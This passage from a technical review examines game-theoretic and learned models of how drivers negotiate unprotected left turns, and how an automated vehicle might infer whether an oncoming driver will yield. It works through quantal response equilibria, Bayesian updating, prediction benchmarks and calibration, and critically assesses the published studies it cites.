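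Players in such a game choose without seeing each other's choice. In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, acts first, and the other, the follower, sees that action and responds. The leader can work out the follower's best response to each action and choose accordingly. With the payoffs above, a turning driver who leads will go, because the through driver's best response is to brake, and a through driver who leads will keep speed, because the turning driver's best response is to wait. The leader passes first in both cases, so both drivers have a reason to commit early, for instance by pulling forward or speeding up.

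A leader-follower game can fail if the drivers disagree about who is leading. *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes tests of both kinds of game at a crossing, in simulation and on a small test car. Two vehicles could collide if both acted as leaders, or each yield to the other if both acted as followers. Under simultaneous Nash play, the vehicles could stop and wait for each other indefinitely. Consistent roles prevented these failures in the tested scenarios, but an automated vehicle cannot assign a role to a human driver.

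No single kind of game fits all real traffic. In *Choose Your Game Wisely*, Li, Nie and colleagues (2026) searched six sets of recorded trajectories for the moment when each vehicle's speed departed from that expected for its lane and destination. The INTERACTION set contained 436 conflicts between vehicles coming from different directions. In 44% of these, all the speed changes came within 0.4 s of each other, as expected from simultaneous decisions. In 49%, the vehicles changed speed in a clear order, and in 7% only one vehicle changed speed.

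Drivers seldom react within 0.4 s, so in the 44% of cases, probably neither driver was responding to the other's change. In the cases across the six sets where one vehicle changed first, the same vehicle usually kept changing first, which resembles a leader and a follower. But Li and colleagues found that the later change was not always a measurable response to the earlier one. For example, a through driver who slows after a turning car creeps forward may be slowing for another reason.

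### The first turn-or-wait games

Yalda Rahmati and Alireza Talebpour presented an early left-turn game of this kind at a conference in 2017. It was a simultaneous game with a Nash equilibrium, for traffic that mixes human drivers and automated vehicles. The follow-up, *Helping Automated Vehicles With Left-Turn Maneuvers* (Rahmati, Khajeh-Hosseini and Talebpour, 2021), also used a Stackelberg structure. The turning driver could turn or wait, and the through driver could keep driving or slow down.

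This version calculates each payoff from the situation and adds a random error. The error stands for whatever the analyst cannot measure, such as how much of a hurry a driver is in. With it, the model gives a probability for each action, whereas a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium without the error predicts that every driver in the same situation will do the same thing.

Rahmati and colleagues used data from a field test in which an automated vehicle's own sensors recorded the traffic. Drone video would have covered the junction better, but a model built from the vehicle's sensor data uses only quantities the vehicle can obtain on the road, with realistic errors. They report that the model captured human drivers' behaviour well and handled uncertainty in the surroundings. Lian and colleagues report that the simultaneous version of the game correctly predicted the choice between turning and waiting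 82.1% of the time.

In the dissertation *Modeling interactions in a collaborative connected automated transportation system*, Rahmati (2022) sets out to predict what drivers and pedestrians will do, and criticises the common assumption that people's behaviour will stay the same once automated vehicles are widespread. In a game-theoretic model, drivers who come to expect automated vehicles to brake will turn more often, even though the payoffs have not changed.

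### Drivers who make mistakes

A Nash equilibrium also requires drivers to choose the best action every time, even when it is only slightly better than the alternative. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, relaxed this requirement. In a quantal response equilibrium, players choose better actions more often but sometimes make mistakes, and costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. In the usual logit form, the probability that a player chooses action a is

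P(a) = e^(λU(a)) / Σ e^(λU(a′))

where U(a) is the expected payoff of action a, given how likely the other player is to choose each of theirs, and the sum runs over all the actions a′ open to the player. It is an equilibrium because each player's expectations are correct. The turning driver responds to the probability with which the through driver really brakes, mistakes included, and the reverse also holds.

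The rationality parameter λ sets how strongly choices depend on payoffs. At λ = 0 the player chooses entirely at random, and as λ grows without limit the equilibrium approaches a Nash equilibrium. With two actions, the formula gives the same S-shaped curve as the gap acceptance model, except that the difference in payoffs replaces the gap and λ is the slope. Doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling λ, so values of λ are comparable only between models that measure payoffs on the same scale.

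To apply the formula to the table above, let p be the probability that the turning driver goes and q the probability that the through driver brakes. Going has an expected payoff of 3q − 10(1 − q) and waiting has one of −q, so the difference is 14q − 10. For the through driver, braking is worth −1 in either case and keeping speed is worth 2 − 12p, a difference of 12p − 3. The equilibrium has to satisfy two equations at once:

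p = 1 / (1 + e^(−λ(14q − 10)))

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−λ(12p − 3)))

One can solve the two equations by repeated substitution. At λ = 0.2, starting from p = 0.5, the second equation gives q = 0.65, the first then gives p = 0.45, and the values settle at p = 0.42 and q = 0.60. This is the only equilibrium at that λ. At λ = 1 there are two stable equilibria, and the result depends on the starting point.

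| | λ = 0.2 | λ = 1, turning driver first | λ = 1, through driver first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning driver goes | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.0001 |
| Through driver brakes | 0.60 | 0.9998 | 0.05 |
| Both press on | 17% | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| Both hold back | 35% | 2% | 5% |

At λ = 0.2, more than half of encounters begin with a misunderstanding. At λ = 1, misunderstandings are rare, but there are two self-sustaining equilibria with opposite patterns of behaviour. In one, everyone expects the turning driver to wait, so waiting is the sensible choice. A third equilibrium lies between them, at p = 0.30 and q = 0.65, but it is unstable, so a slight shift in expectations would move the drivers away from it.

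An automated vehicle cannot predict from the payoffs and λ which of the two stable patterns it will meet. It needs other information, such as who has right of way, what local drivers usually do, or how the other driver is moving.

McKelvey and Palfrey showed how to single out one equilibrium mathematically. At λ = 0 there is only one, and the analyst can follow it continuously as λ rises. In the example, this path leads to the turning driver going first, although the law requires that driver to yield. If the turning driver's payoff for going first were 2 instead of 3, the path would lead to the through driver going first. No one can measure drivers' payoffs that precisely, so the procedure is a poor guide to who will go first.

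The 2026 survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* likewise describes specifying payoffs as demanding. It suggests that future work should test whether simulated players settle on realistic equilibria.

Errors matter less when one driver can see what the other has done. *Game-Theoretic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Competitive Human Driving* (2026) combines quantal response with a leader and a follower to model drivers who cut in from another lane. Applied to the left turn at λ = 0.2, with the turning driver as leader, the same method predicts that the through driver brakes 86% of the time after seeing the other car go. The turning driver anticipates this and goes 57% of the time. Neither driver yields in 8% of encounters, about half as often as when they choose simultaneously.

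A quantal response model can fit its data well and still be wrong. In *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) proved that the general form of the model can reproduce any pattern of behaviour in any game of this type if the analyst is free to choose how the errors are distributed. The logit form specifies the shape of the error distribution, so data can contradict the model when the payoffs are fixed. Fitting the payoffs to the data restores much of the flexibility, and good predictions on new data are then more convincing evidence than a good fit.

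### A quantal response model of left turns

Turn-or-wait games predict who goes first but don't describe how the cars move. In the model of Lian and colleagues, both drivers repeatedly choose an acceleration as they approach each other. The turning driver can choose −1, 0 or 1 m/s², and the through driver −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2 m/s². Each step is a game with 15 possible outcomes, and its quantal response equilibrium gives a probability for each acceleration.

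Each driver's payoff is a weighted sum of three terms:

- The safety term is the driver's own time to arrival plus the difference between the two vehicles' times to arrival.
- The efficiency term is the time needed to reach the exit lane at the present speed, with a minus sign.
- The traffic rule term is a constant, 0.5 for the turning driver and 1 for the through driver.

The weights add to one, but they differ between the 15 outcomes because Lian and colleagues argue that a driver who accelerates values safety differently from one who brakes. The rule term is a constant that a driver receives whatever they do, so it can affect their choice only through differences in the fitted weights. The through driver's higher value therefore gives them no priority by itself.

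Lian and colleagues also let λ vary with a driver's distance from the point where the paths cross, and learned its values from data along with the weights. The fitting procedure adjusts λ and the weights to make the recorded accelerations as probable as possible, recalculates the equilibrium and repeats until the probabilities stop changing. λ rose as through drivers approached the crossing point, meaning their choices followed the payoffs more closely. For turning drivers, λ peaked 12 m from that point. On average, turning drivers gave safety about half the total weight, while through drivers gave slightly more weight to efficiency than to safety.

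The data came from 132 minutes of drone video of two junctions at either end of a large parking garage in Florida. Both had traffic lights with a permissive green. Lian and colleagues found 819 usable frames in which a turning and a through vehicle were in conflict, and used 70% of them to fit the model. On the test data, the model predicted the turning driver's acceleration correctly 78.8% of the time and the through driver's 78.5% of the time.

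They then ran 1,000 simulated encounters from random starting positions and speeds. For comparison, they used a Nash version of the game and an unfitted version of the quantal response model, which kept the initial weights and λ.

| Model | Collisions in 1,000 runs | Average time until both vehicles finished | Average fuel use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantal response, fitted | 19 | 9.11 s | 37.2 mL |
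| Quantal response, unfitted | 15 | 9.17 s | 37.2 mL |
| Nash | 23 | 10.20 s | 43.0 mL |

Lian and colleagues conclude that their model is more realistic and efficient than Nash models. It is clearly more efficient, but fitting it to the Florida drivers contributed almost nothing to that gain, because the unfitted model was only 0.06 s slower. The fitted model had four more collisions than the unfitted one and four fewer than the Nash model. Both differences could easily be chance, so the simulations provide no evidence that fitting the model to human drivers made it safer.

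The evidence that the model is realistic is weaker still. Only about 570 frames were available to fit its 60 free weights and the values of λ, although smoothing between neighbouring outcomes reduces the effective number of weights. The frames are also not independent. At 30 frames per second, 819 consecutive frames would last just 27 s, and frames from one encounter look much alike. If frames from the same encounter were in both the fitting and the test data, the test was easier than it appears. Lian and colleagues also kept the parameters that scored best on the test data, which tends to inflate the reported accuracy.

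The 78.8% score can't be judged against the 82.1% for turn-or-wait decisions, as the paper does, because choosing between two manoeuvres is a different task from choosing among three or five accelerations. A more useful comparison would have been the score from always predicting the most common acceleration, which might have been nearly as high if most drivers held their speed in most frames.

In one of two encounters that Lian and colleagues describe in more detail, both vehicles started at 11 km/h and about 23 m from the crossing point. Under Nash play, the through driver braked fully and let the turning vehicle go first. Under the fitted model, the through driver went first while the turning vehicle edged forward. The post-encroachment time (PET) was 4.69 s under Nash and 1.16 s under the fitted model. The case study compares models and does not report whether drivers in the video behaved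 that way, although edging forward does look human.

The simulated drivers also make fewer mistakes than the theory implies. In the other encounter, the through vehicle was 34 m away at 29 km/h, and the model gave its driver a 29% chance of braking at 2 m/s² and a 16% chance of accelerating at 2 m/s². The simulation blends the most likely action with the average of all the actions, rather than drawing one at random, and the result here is gentle braking at about 0.35 m/s². It therefore never produces a through driver who unexpectedly speeds up, which is the behaviour an automated vehicle most needs to prepare for.

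These drivers also cannot brake hard. A turning vehicle that starts at 36 km/h and can brake at no more than 1 m/s² needs at least 50 m to stop, but every run started within 40 m of the crossing point. Some of the collisions may therefore result from the limited choice of actions rather than bad decisions.

### How much mutual response improves predictions

Larger data sets allow a better test of whether games describe real drivers. In *Solution Concepts in Hierarchical Games under Bounded Rationality*, Sarkar and Czarnecki (2020) compared 25 game models on 3,913 road users at a busy junction with signals. They set up a new game every second for each vehicle turning left or right, including unprotected left turns, and looked five seconds ahead. In each game, drivers first choose a manoeuvre, such as turning or waiting, and then a trajectory to carry it out.

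The models differed in how drivers reason about each other. Some assumed that people think only a limited number of steps ahead, as in "I expect you to expect me to wait". The model that fit best assumed that drivers choose manoeuvres according to a Nash equilibrium but make quantal errors around it. To predict what others might do, they consider a typical trajectory and the most extreme ones that the manoeuvre allows. This model differs slightly from quantal response equilibrium, in which drivers also allow for each other's errors, but its fit supports the same idea that people respond to payoffs imperfectly. Each model's performance varied considerably with the situation, so the ranking may not hold for left turns alone.

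All 25 were games, so the comparison does not show how much modelling mutual response helps. Khakpour, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Heterogeneous Driver Interactions at Urban Intersections*. In a differential game, drivers choose their steering and acceleration continuously, so one calculation gives both the order in which they pass and their exact paths. Khakpour and colleagues fitted ten parameters, including a delay of up to 3 s in perceiving other vehicles, for each of 819 vehicles (unrelated to Lian's 819 frames) at four junctions in Washington, D.C.

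Given only the routes of 96 vehicles it had not been fitted to, the model predicted their positions with an average error of 7.4 m. In repeated tests on different parts of the data, it was 3.6 m more accurate than SUMO, a widely used traffic simulator that relies on rules for following and giving way. Modelling drivers' responses to each other added a small but statistically significant improvement, making the model 0.33 m more accurate than a version in which each driver plans independently. Most of the advantage over SUMO therefore came from better modelling of how individuals drive.

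Averages over all vehicles might understate the importance of mutual response, because many drivers cross a junction without having to negotiate with anyone. Mutual response should matter most in close encounters, where recorded data help least. When Khakpour and colleagues simulated conflicts tighter than any in the recordings, 43% ended in a collision. They could not estimate from the recordings how much weight drivers give to avoiding a predicted conflict, because almost any value fitted the data equally well.

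Khakpour and colleagues eliminated these collisions by choosing the weights for conflict and steering to meet safety and comfort targets, and by penalising near-contact more heavily. This is reasonable for a simulator, but it means that in the closest encounters the simulated drivers behave as the designers chose, with little evidence of what people would do. Khakpour and colleagues make a similar criticism of earlier work, noting that researchers have mostly tested game-theoretic models fitted to recorded traffic, including the quantal response model of left turns, in simulation, on a single manoeuvre or over short periods.

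### When the other driver's type is unknown

Unlike the games so far, a Bayesian game doesn't require each driver to know the other's payoffs. Each driver has a type, such as aggressive or conservative, which determines their payoffs or available actions. Drivers know their own type but have only probabilities for the other's, and they choose the action with the highest expected payoff given those probabilities.

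With the payoffs from the earlier table, the turning vehicle does better by going than by waiting if the through driver brakes with a probability above 10/14, or 71%. Suppose half of through drivers are courteous and brake for a turning car 95% of the time, while the rest are in a hurry and brake 20% of the time. On average, through drivers brake 57.5% of the time, so the turning vehicle should wait.

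Then the through car slows slightly. If 60% of courteous drivers and 10% of hurried ones would have done so by this point, Bayes' rule raises the probability that the driver is courteous from 50% to 86%. The chance of braking rises to 84%, and going becomes the better choice. In a full Bayesian game, the equilibrium would determine the braking rates of the two types, because each type also responds to what the turning vehicle is likely to do.

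The example also shows that the decision to turn depends heavily on the payoff for a conflict. If that payoff were −1,000 instead of −10, the turning vehicle would have to be 99.6% sure that the other driver would brake, so even being certain that the driver is courteous would not be enough.

In *Integrated Decision Making and Trajectory Planning for Autonomous Driving Under Multimodal Uncertainties*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) applied a Bayesian game to an automated vehicle turning left at a junction without signals. One simulated human driver approached from the automated vehicle's left and another from the opposite direction, and all three vehicles started at 7 m/s (25 km/h). Each driver's type combined a direction of travel with either an aggressive or a conservative style. Aggressive drivers could aim for speeds of 7 to 12 m/s, and conservative ones for 0 to 6 m/s. Drivers of either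 style could also shift sideways by up to a metre to avoid another vehicle.

The automated vehicle started with equal probabilities for all types and updated them as it watched the others move. While doing this, it repeatedly calculated an equilibrium and carried out the first part of its plan. It usually slowed at first, while the other drivers' intentions were unclear. It then turned in front of them if both were going straight and conservative, or let them pass if both were aggressive. Huang and colleagues used a looser kind of equilibrium than Nash because they could compute it in well under a second.

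The automated vehicle that considered driver types had no collisions in 40 runs covering eight combinations of human driver types. One that played an ordinary game, without considering types, collided in 15 of 40 runs. It could calculate an equilibrium in which another driver yielded, then act on it even though that driver did not intend to yield. A simple left-turn game has two stable equilibria, so any planner that assumes everyone has settled on the same one runs this risk.

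The comparison is a good reason to keep several possibilities open, but it provides little evidence about how safe the method would be on the road. With no collisions in 40 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 7%. More importantly, the simulated human drivers were playing the same Bayesian game as the automated vehicle, and their types were all on its list, so conditions were nearly ideal for its beliefs to become accurate. Huang and colleagues also assume that all vehicles hold the same beliefs about each other because all have seen the same movements, but at a real junction a queue of waiting cars can hide one driver's movements from another.

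A driver who has not noticed the other vehicle fits none of the types in this simulation, because such a driver is not considering how the other will respond. Choi's crash data suggest that this is a common cause of left-turn crashes. A designer could add an unaware type that continues regardless of what the automated vehicle does. Without this addition, the automated vehicle can never assign any probability to that type using Bayes' rule, and it will interpret an inattentive driver's movements as those of an aggressive or conservative one.

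## Inferring what a particular driver intends

Gap acceptance curves and game-theoretic models describe drivers in general. They can give an automated vehicle a first estimate of how likely an oncoming driver is to yield. The vehicle then has a few seconds to watch that driver and revise the estimate.

No sensor measures intent, so a designer has to define it by something observable. In *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty*, Kılınç, Kleikamp and Viti (2026) ask only whether a manoeuvre will happen within a set time, from one to six seconds. They study lane changes on German highways, but the definition also works for left turns. A waiting driver counts as intending to turn if the car enters the conflict zone within, say, the next 4 s, and a through driver counts as intending to yield if they let the turning vehicle cross first.

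### Cues and how they mislead

| Cue | Usual reading | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Speed change | A through driver who slows will yield | The driver may be slowing for a pedestrian or a bump, and then speed up again |
| Lane | A car in a right-turn lane will turn off | Some drivers go straight on from it |
| Turn signal | A through car signalling right will leave before the conflict zone | The signal may be left over from a lane change |
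| Position | A waiting driver who creeps forward is about to turn | The driver may only want a better view |
| Wheel angle | Front wheels turned left mean the car is about to go | Some drivers wait with the wheels turned, and others keep them straight until they move |
| Headlight flash | The driver is offering to yield | The flash may mean "keep out of my way", or be meant for someone else |

A driver's lane does not always show where the driver will go. In San Francisco in 2022, a Cruise automated vehicle turned left across the path of a car that went straight from a right-turn lane.

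Several cues can also be wrong together. A driver going straight through the junction to a driveway just past it will signal right, slow down and keep to the right, much like a driver turning right at the junction. All three cues have the same cause, so an automated vehicle that treats them as independent evidence will greatly overestimate the probability that the driver will turn at the junction.

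### Updating a belief

Bayes' rule gives the correct size of the revision. Suppose 20% of through drivers yield in a given situation. This is the prior probability. The oncoming car then brakes mildly, which 60% of yielding drivers do by this point and 10% of the others. Out of 100 drivers, 20 will yield and 12 of them brake mildly. The other 80 will not yield, but 8 of them brake mildly too. Of the 20 drivers who brake, 12 yield, so the revised or posterior probability is 60%:

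P(yields | brakes) = (0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.6

Yielding is now the more likely outcome, but not likely enough to justify turning. If the gap is too short unless the other driver yields, the automated vehicle would be in conflict with four of every ten drivers who brake like this. In the illustrative left-turn game, the turning vehicle had to be more than 71% sure that the other driver would yield, or 99.6% sure when a conflict carried a larger penalty. Getting from 20% to 99.6% on a single cue would require one about 1,000 times as common among yielding drivers as among the rest, whereas mild braking is only six times as common.

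A vehicle that counts every video frame as new evidence becomes overconfident. A camera that takes ten frames a second records the same braking again 0.1 s later. If the vehicle applies the factor of six again, its estimate rises to 90%, and the next two frames raise it to 98% and then 99.7%. The estimate passes even the strictest threshold within 0.3 s, although these frames added no new information.

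It is a mistake to count each frame as separate evidence, because a car braking in one frame will almost certainly be braking in the next, whatever its driver intends. The vehicle should instead calculate how likely the new frame is given the earlier ones. That likelihood is nearly the same whether or not the driver intends to yield, so the estimated probability of yielding should stay near 60%. Sustained braking is more informative. If 80% of the yielding drivers who braked are still braking a second later, compared with 30% of the non-yielding drivers who braked, then seeing the car still braking at that point raises the probability to 80%.

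Kılınç and colleagues repeat the update 25 times a second using a hidden Markov model, a standard way to track something that cannot be observed directly. Before each update, the model moves a little probability between the possible intentions, because drivers can change their minds. It then weighs each intention by how well that intention explains the latest observation. The standard form of this model treats observations as independent once the intention is known, so repeated frames can make it overconfident. Kılınç and colleagues adjust the resulting probabilities to match how often lane changes really happen.

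They pay particular attention to missing observations. If a queue of cars hides the oncoming car's front wheels, recording the wheels as straight would create a false cue, and discarding the whole observation would also lose the car's speed. One of their two models instead calculates the probabilities from whatever remains visible.

### When two drivers agree on who goes first

In *Recognizing Intentions of Conflicting Vehicles and Analyzing of Intention Consistency*, Zhou, Hang and Sun (2025) studied how human drivers reach agreement at unprotected left turns without communicating directly. They used two sets of recordings. The first was a video of a Shanghai junction with traffic lights but no left-turn phase. It was filmed between 16:00 and 17:40 and included 210 turning vehicles and 801 oncoming ones. The second was inD, a public set of drone recordings from four junctions without signals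 in Aachen, Germany. They kept pairs of vehicles whose times to arrival came within 3 s of each other.

Their measure of intent is the acceleration the other vehicle would need to reach the crossing point at the same moment as one's own:

a = 2(d − vT) / T²

Here d and v are the other vehicle's distance and speed, and T is one's own time to arrival. Suppose a turning car is 3 s from the crossing point and a through car is travelling at 15 m/s. If the through car is 60 m away, it would have to accelerate at 3.3 m/s² just to arrive at the same time, so its driver will probably let the turning car go first. If it is 30 m away, it would have to brake at 3.3 m/s² to avoid arriving first, so it will probably go first. The measure doesn't work for a car waiting at rest, because its time to arrival at its present speed is infinite.

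Zhou, Hang and Sun used the two quantities that make up this acceleration to train a simple classifier that predicts who will go first, once from each driver's point of view. For pairs of cars, it was right 96% to 97% of the time in Shanghai and 86% to 89% in Aachen. These figures probably overstate its accuracy, because they include moments just before the crossing, when the order is obvious, and the article describes no separate test data.

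The drivers' intentions conflict when the two predictions are inconsistent, for instance when each driver appears to expect to go first. This was common while both vehicles were far away. Once either vehicle was less than 3 s from the crossing point, the drivers had settled on who would go first in 90% of encounters. For the last 2 s, the article's conclusion reports 98%, while its abstract reports an average of more than 95%.

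An automated vehicle often has to decide before then. A through vehicle travelling at 15 m/s is 30 m away with 2 s left, and would have to brake immediately at 3.75 m/s² to stop in time. The turning vehicle in the worked example has a clearing time of 4.4 s, so it must decide at least 2.4 s before the oncoming car gets that close. Physics also explains some of the late agreement, since a car 2 s away at full speed will usually go first whether or not the drivers have understood each other.

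The two datasets differed in who had priority. In Aachen, most turning drivers waited if both vehicles would have arrived together, and intentions conflicted mainly when the turning car would have arrived first. In some situations where most drivers would have turned first, 20% to 60% of turning drivers in Aachen still waited. In Shanghai, conflicts were spread around the point where both vehicles would have arrived together, which suggests that drivers treated the two directions as having equal priority.

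National driving habits may not explain this, because the Shanghai junction had signals and the Aachen junctions did not, and the Shanghai data come from less than two hours at one place. Vehicle type also mattered in Aachen, where encounters with heavy trucks had a wider range of conflicting intentions. Agreement came especially late when a truck was turning left in front of a car, mostly because the car's driver was cautious.

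### How learned predictors work

Current predictors learn how cues relate to outcomes from large collections of recorded traffic. Their inputs are usually a map and the recent movements of everyone nearby. In *Interaction Prediction*, a public benchmark run by the robotaxi company Waymo, a predictor receives one second of movement and must forecast the positions of two interacting road users over the next eight seconds. It can produce up to six forecasts, each with a confidence score.

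Most predictors consist of two neural networks. An encoder condenses the map and movements into a numerical summary of the scene, and a decoder uses that summary to produce several candidate trajectories, each with a score. For a car waiting to turn left, the candidates might include turning at once, waiting, and creeping forward then stopping.

Training such a model is difficult because each recording shows only one outcome. The usual method corrects only the candidate closest to what happened, so the others get little guidance and may become near copies of the most likely one, a problem called mode collapse. *Mode-as-Sequence* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) produces the candidates in order, each taking account of those before it. Training rewards the earliest candidate that is close enough to the recorded path, which leaves later ones free to cover other manoeuvres.

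A predictor can forecast each vehicle separately or both together. *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that separate forecasts can combine into impossible scenes in which vehicles drive through each other. Suppose a predictor gives the turning car a 50% chance of going and the through car a 50% chance of braking. The two drivers might always coordinate, or neither might yield in a quarter of encounters. The separate probabilities are the same in both cases, but a joint forecast can distinguish them because it scores each combination of actions.

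Joint forecasts still leave out the automated vehicle's influence on other drivers. If the vehicle predicts first and plans afterwards, it may wait forever for a gap that other drivers would open if it started to move. Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues (2026) address this in *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* by making a separate prediction for each plan the automated vehicle is considering. For each plan, a neural network generates several possible reactions step by step, and the planner weights the resulting collision risks by their probabilities.

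Predictions based on the assumption that everyone else reacts to the automated vehicle can make it too assertive. Recorded traffic can reinforce this assumption. Drivers often turn because the oncoming car is already slowing, but a model trained on those turns may learn that turning makes oncoming cars slow down.

Mustafa and colleagues tested unprotected left turns separately, with 20 simulated runs for each planner and simulated drivers who ranged from cooperative to uncooperative.

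| How the planner predicts | Collisions | Deadlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Several reactions to each plan, with probabilities updated along the way | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| The same, but with fixed probabilities | 2 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Only the likeliest reaction to each plan | 2 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Reactions to the previous plan only | 1 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| No reaction to the vehicle's plan | 1 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

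With so few runs, all of these differences could be due to chance. The excessive assertiveness is clearer in the motorway merging test. There, the three simpler planners that allowed for reactions collided in 12 of 60 runs, the planner that ignored reactions collided in 2 of 20, and the full method collided in none of 20.

Some newer systems build this kind of prediction into a single large driving model. *DriveFoundry* (2026), from the carmaker Xiaomi, describes a model that can predict what the cameras would show one, two and three seconds into each candidate plan, and then scores the plans. Its main results cover the vehicle's own path and simulated driving, not how often the model correctly predicts another driver's intent.

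### What average scores hide

The 2025 Waymo contest is the most recent formal one, since Waymo's *Challenges* page announces none for 2026, although the leaderboards remain open. A version of the *Mode-as-Sequence* model won the interaction contest with a miss rate of 37.8%, the share of cases in which none of its six joint forecasts placed both road users close enough to where they actually went. The runner-up, described in *IMPACT* by Sun, Yue and colleagues, was designed to predict intentions alongside trajectories and had a miss rate of 43.2%.

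On Waymo's test of single road users, a related version of the winning model missed only 12.4%. If its errors on two road users were independent and equally frequent, it would miss at least one of them 23% of the time, so having to predict both correctly does not fully explain the higher figure. The scenes also differ, because Waymo picks the interacting pairs partly for interesting behaviour.

Neither number is a result for left turns. For one of its measures, Waymo groups cases by manoeuvre, with a separate group for left turns, but it classifies each case only by the path of the road user listed first in the file. A left turn across traffic counts as "straight" if the through vehicle is listed first. The limits for a correct forecast are also loose for this purpose. Five seconds ahead, a forecast for a car at 15 m/s can be off by 3.6 m along its path, or 0.24 s, and still count as correct,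 but the turning vehicle in the worked example has only 0.6 s to spare.

The most common measure of prediction error, average displacement error, is the average distance between the predicted and real positions. Suppose 50 of 1,000 waiting cars turn in front of an automated vehicle. One predictor always predicts that the car will wait. Its error is 0.1 m for cars that wait and 6 m for cars that turn, which averages to about 0.4 m. A second predictor correctly predicts every turn, but its predicted positions are off by 0.5 m for every car. The first predictor gets the better score even though it misses all 50 turns, which are the dangerous cases.

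Real data are unbalanced in much the same way. *PRISA* (2026), a study of roadside laser sensors, found that assuming constant velocity gave competitive average errors at junctions because most traffic goes straight. Many benchmarks also score only the most accurate of a model's candidate forecasts, so a model gets full credit for a correct forecast even if it gave that forecast a probability near zero.

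Hugenholtz, Meszaros and colleagues (2025), in *Mode Collapse Happens*, measured whether prediction models correctly forecast which vehicle would go first. They found 41 pairs of vehicles with crossing or merging paths in the validation part of nuScenes, a widely used set of driving recordings from Boston and Singapore. They compared AgentFormer, a neural network from 2021 that makes five joint forecasts, with a model that assumes every vehicle keeps its speed and heading.

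| | AgentFormer | Constant velocity |
|---|---|---|
| Likeliest forecast had the right order from the start | 56% | 78% |
| Likeliest forecast was still wrong just before the order became inevitable | 10% | 2% |
| Average displacement error on all traffic, best forecast | 2.86 m | 3.64 m |

AgentFormer had a lower displacement error because it was allowed five forecasts, but it was worse at predicting which vehicle would go first. In two of the 41 encounters, all five forecasts had the order wrong even at the last moment. The sample is small and AgentFormer is old, so the percentages are weak evidence about the best current models. But the result shows that a model can have a lower displacement error and still be worse at predicting who yields.

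Studies that look at left turns separately find that models miss them or recognise them late. In *JAM*'s (2025) examples, a joint predictor failed to forecast sharp left turns, which were rare in its data, while versions that reserve candidates for each type of manoeuvre did better. *MotoVerse* (2026) tested general-purpose video models on motorcycles and scooters in dense traffic. One of the better models recognised only 13% of left turns from the first fifth of a clip, but 90% from the whole clip, when the turn was already over.

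### Whether the probabilities can be trusted

A predictor is calibrated if its probabilities match how often things happen. Of the drivers it gives a 10% chance of turning, about one in ten should turn. To check this, researchers group predictions by their stated probability and compare the average probability in each group with the share of drivers who turned. The average gap, weighted by group size, is the expected calibration error.

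Waymo's benchmark doesn't test calibration. It uses confidence scores only to rank the forecasts, and the scores need not add up to one. A ranking seems insufficient for planning a left turn, although *Mode-as-Sequence* argues that it is enough for planning. "Yields" ranks above "keeps going" whether its probability is 60% or 99.9%, but only the higher probability might justify relying on the driver to yield. According to *AeroCast* (2026), a paper on predicting drone paths, researchers check the probabilities of most multi-candidate predictors only indirectly.

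Good calibration is not enough either. A predictor that gives every driver the average 20% chance of yielding is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish one driver from another. Calibration over all traffic can also hide large errors on left turns. Suppose a predictor gives a 10% chance of conflict in each of 1,000 cases, and 100 conflicts occur, as predicted. If 100 of those cases were left turns and produced 55 of the conflicts, the predictor greatly underestimated the risk on left turns, where the actual rate was 55%, and overestimated it in the other cases, where the rate was 5%.

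*CoSel* (2026) shows why it matters whether a system overestimates or underestimates risk. It compared predicted collision risks with recorded movements on 22 simulated routes. The system overestimated moderate risks: paths with a predicted risk of 35% led to contact 24% of the time. Such an error mostly delays the vehicle. But when the vehicle relied only on its own sensors, 7.1% of the paths it rated as having no risk also led to contact. Some of these contacts would not have happened in real traffic, because the recorded vehicles could not react. Even so, the most dangerous errors were among the paths that looked safest, which the average calibration error of about 0.07 does not show.

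Designers can often improve calibration without retraining the predictor. Temperature scaling divides all the predictor's raw scores by one number, chosen on separate data, before turning them into probabilities. In one driving study that Kılınç and colleagues cite, this reduced the calibration error from 0.043 to 0.038 without affecting accuracy. Another method, conformal prediction, uses past errors to set the width of the predicted range. *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (2026) found that planners avoiding pedestrians succeeded more often with well-calibrated predictions, though they also took longer routes and waited more. Small improvements in calibration made no noticeable difference.

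### In a city the model has not seen

Calibration measured in one city may not hold in another. In *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings*, Westny, Axelsson and colleagues (2026) trained models on each of 24 datasets and tested them on each of the others, for 552 combinations. Models often did poorly outside their training data because road layouts, behaviour and sensors differed. A measure of how similar two datasets were could be used to estimate how well a model would transfer between them, which could help a developer choose training data for a new city.

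*Locating and Repairing Domain Shift in VLM Trajectory Planning* (2026) describes a model trained in Boston and tested in Singapore. In one scene, the model planned to travel 12.5 m in 3 s where the human driver covered 15.3 m, which is consistent with slower traffic in Boston. The researchers picked this scene because the error was large, and the error concerns the vehicle's own path. Underestimating an oncoming car's speed by the same amount, about 0.9 m/s, would use up roughly half of the 0.6 s to spare in the worked example.

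A difference in who yields could be more dangerous than a difference in speed. Through drivers at the Shanghai junction often let turning cars go first, so a predictor trained there would overestimate the chance that an oncoming driver in Aachen will yield, and an automated vehicle might turn in front of someone who expects it to wait. A predictor trained in Aachen would make the opposite mistake in Shanghai. It would predict that waiting drivers will stay where they are, so an automated vehicle going straight could start braking too late when one of them turns.

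## Using messages from vehicles and the roadside

A camera can only estimate an oncoming car's speed, but the car measures its own speed and braking directly. If the car broadcasts those measurements, an automated vehicle waiting to turn left can use them even when a queue of traffic blocks its view.

### What a car can broadcast

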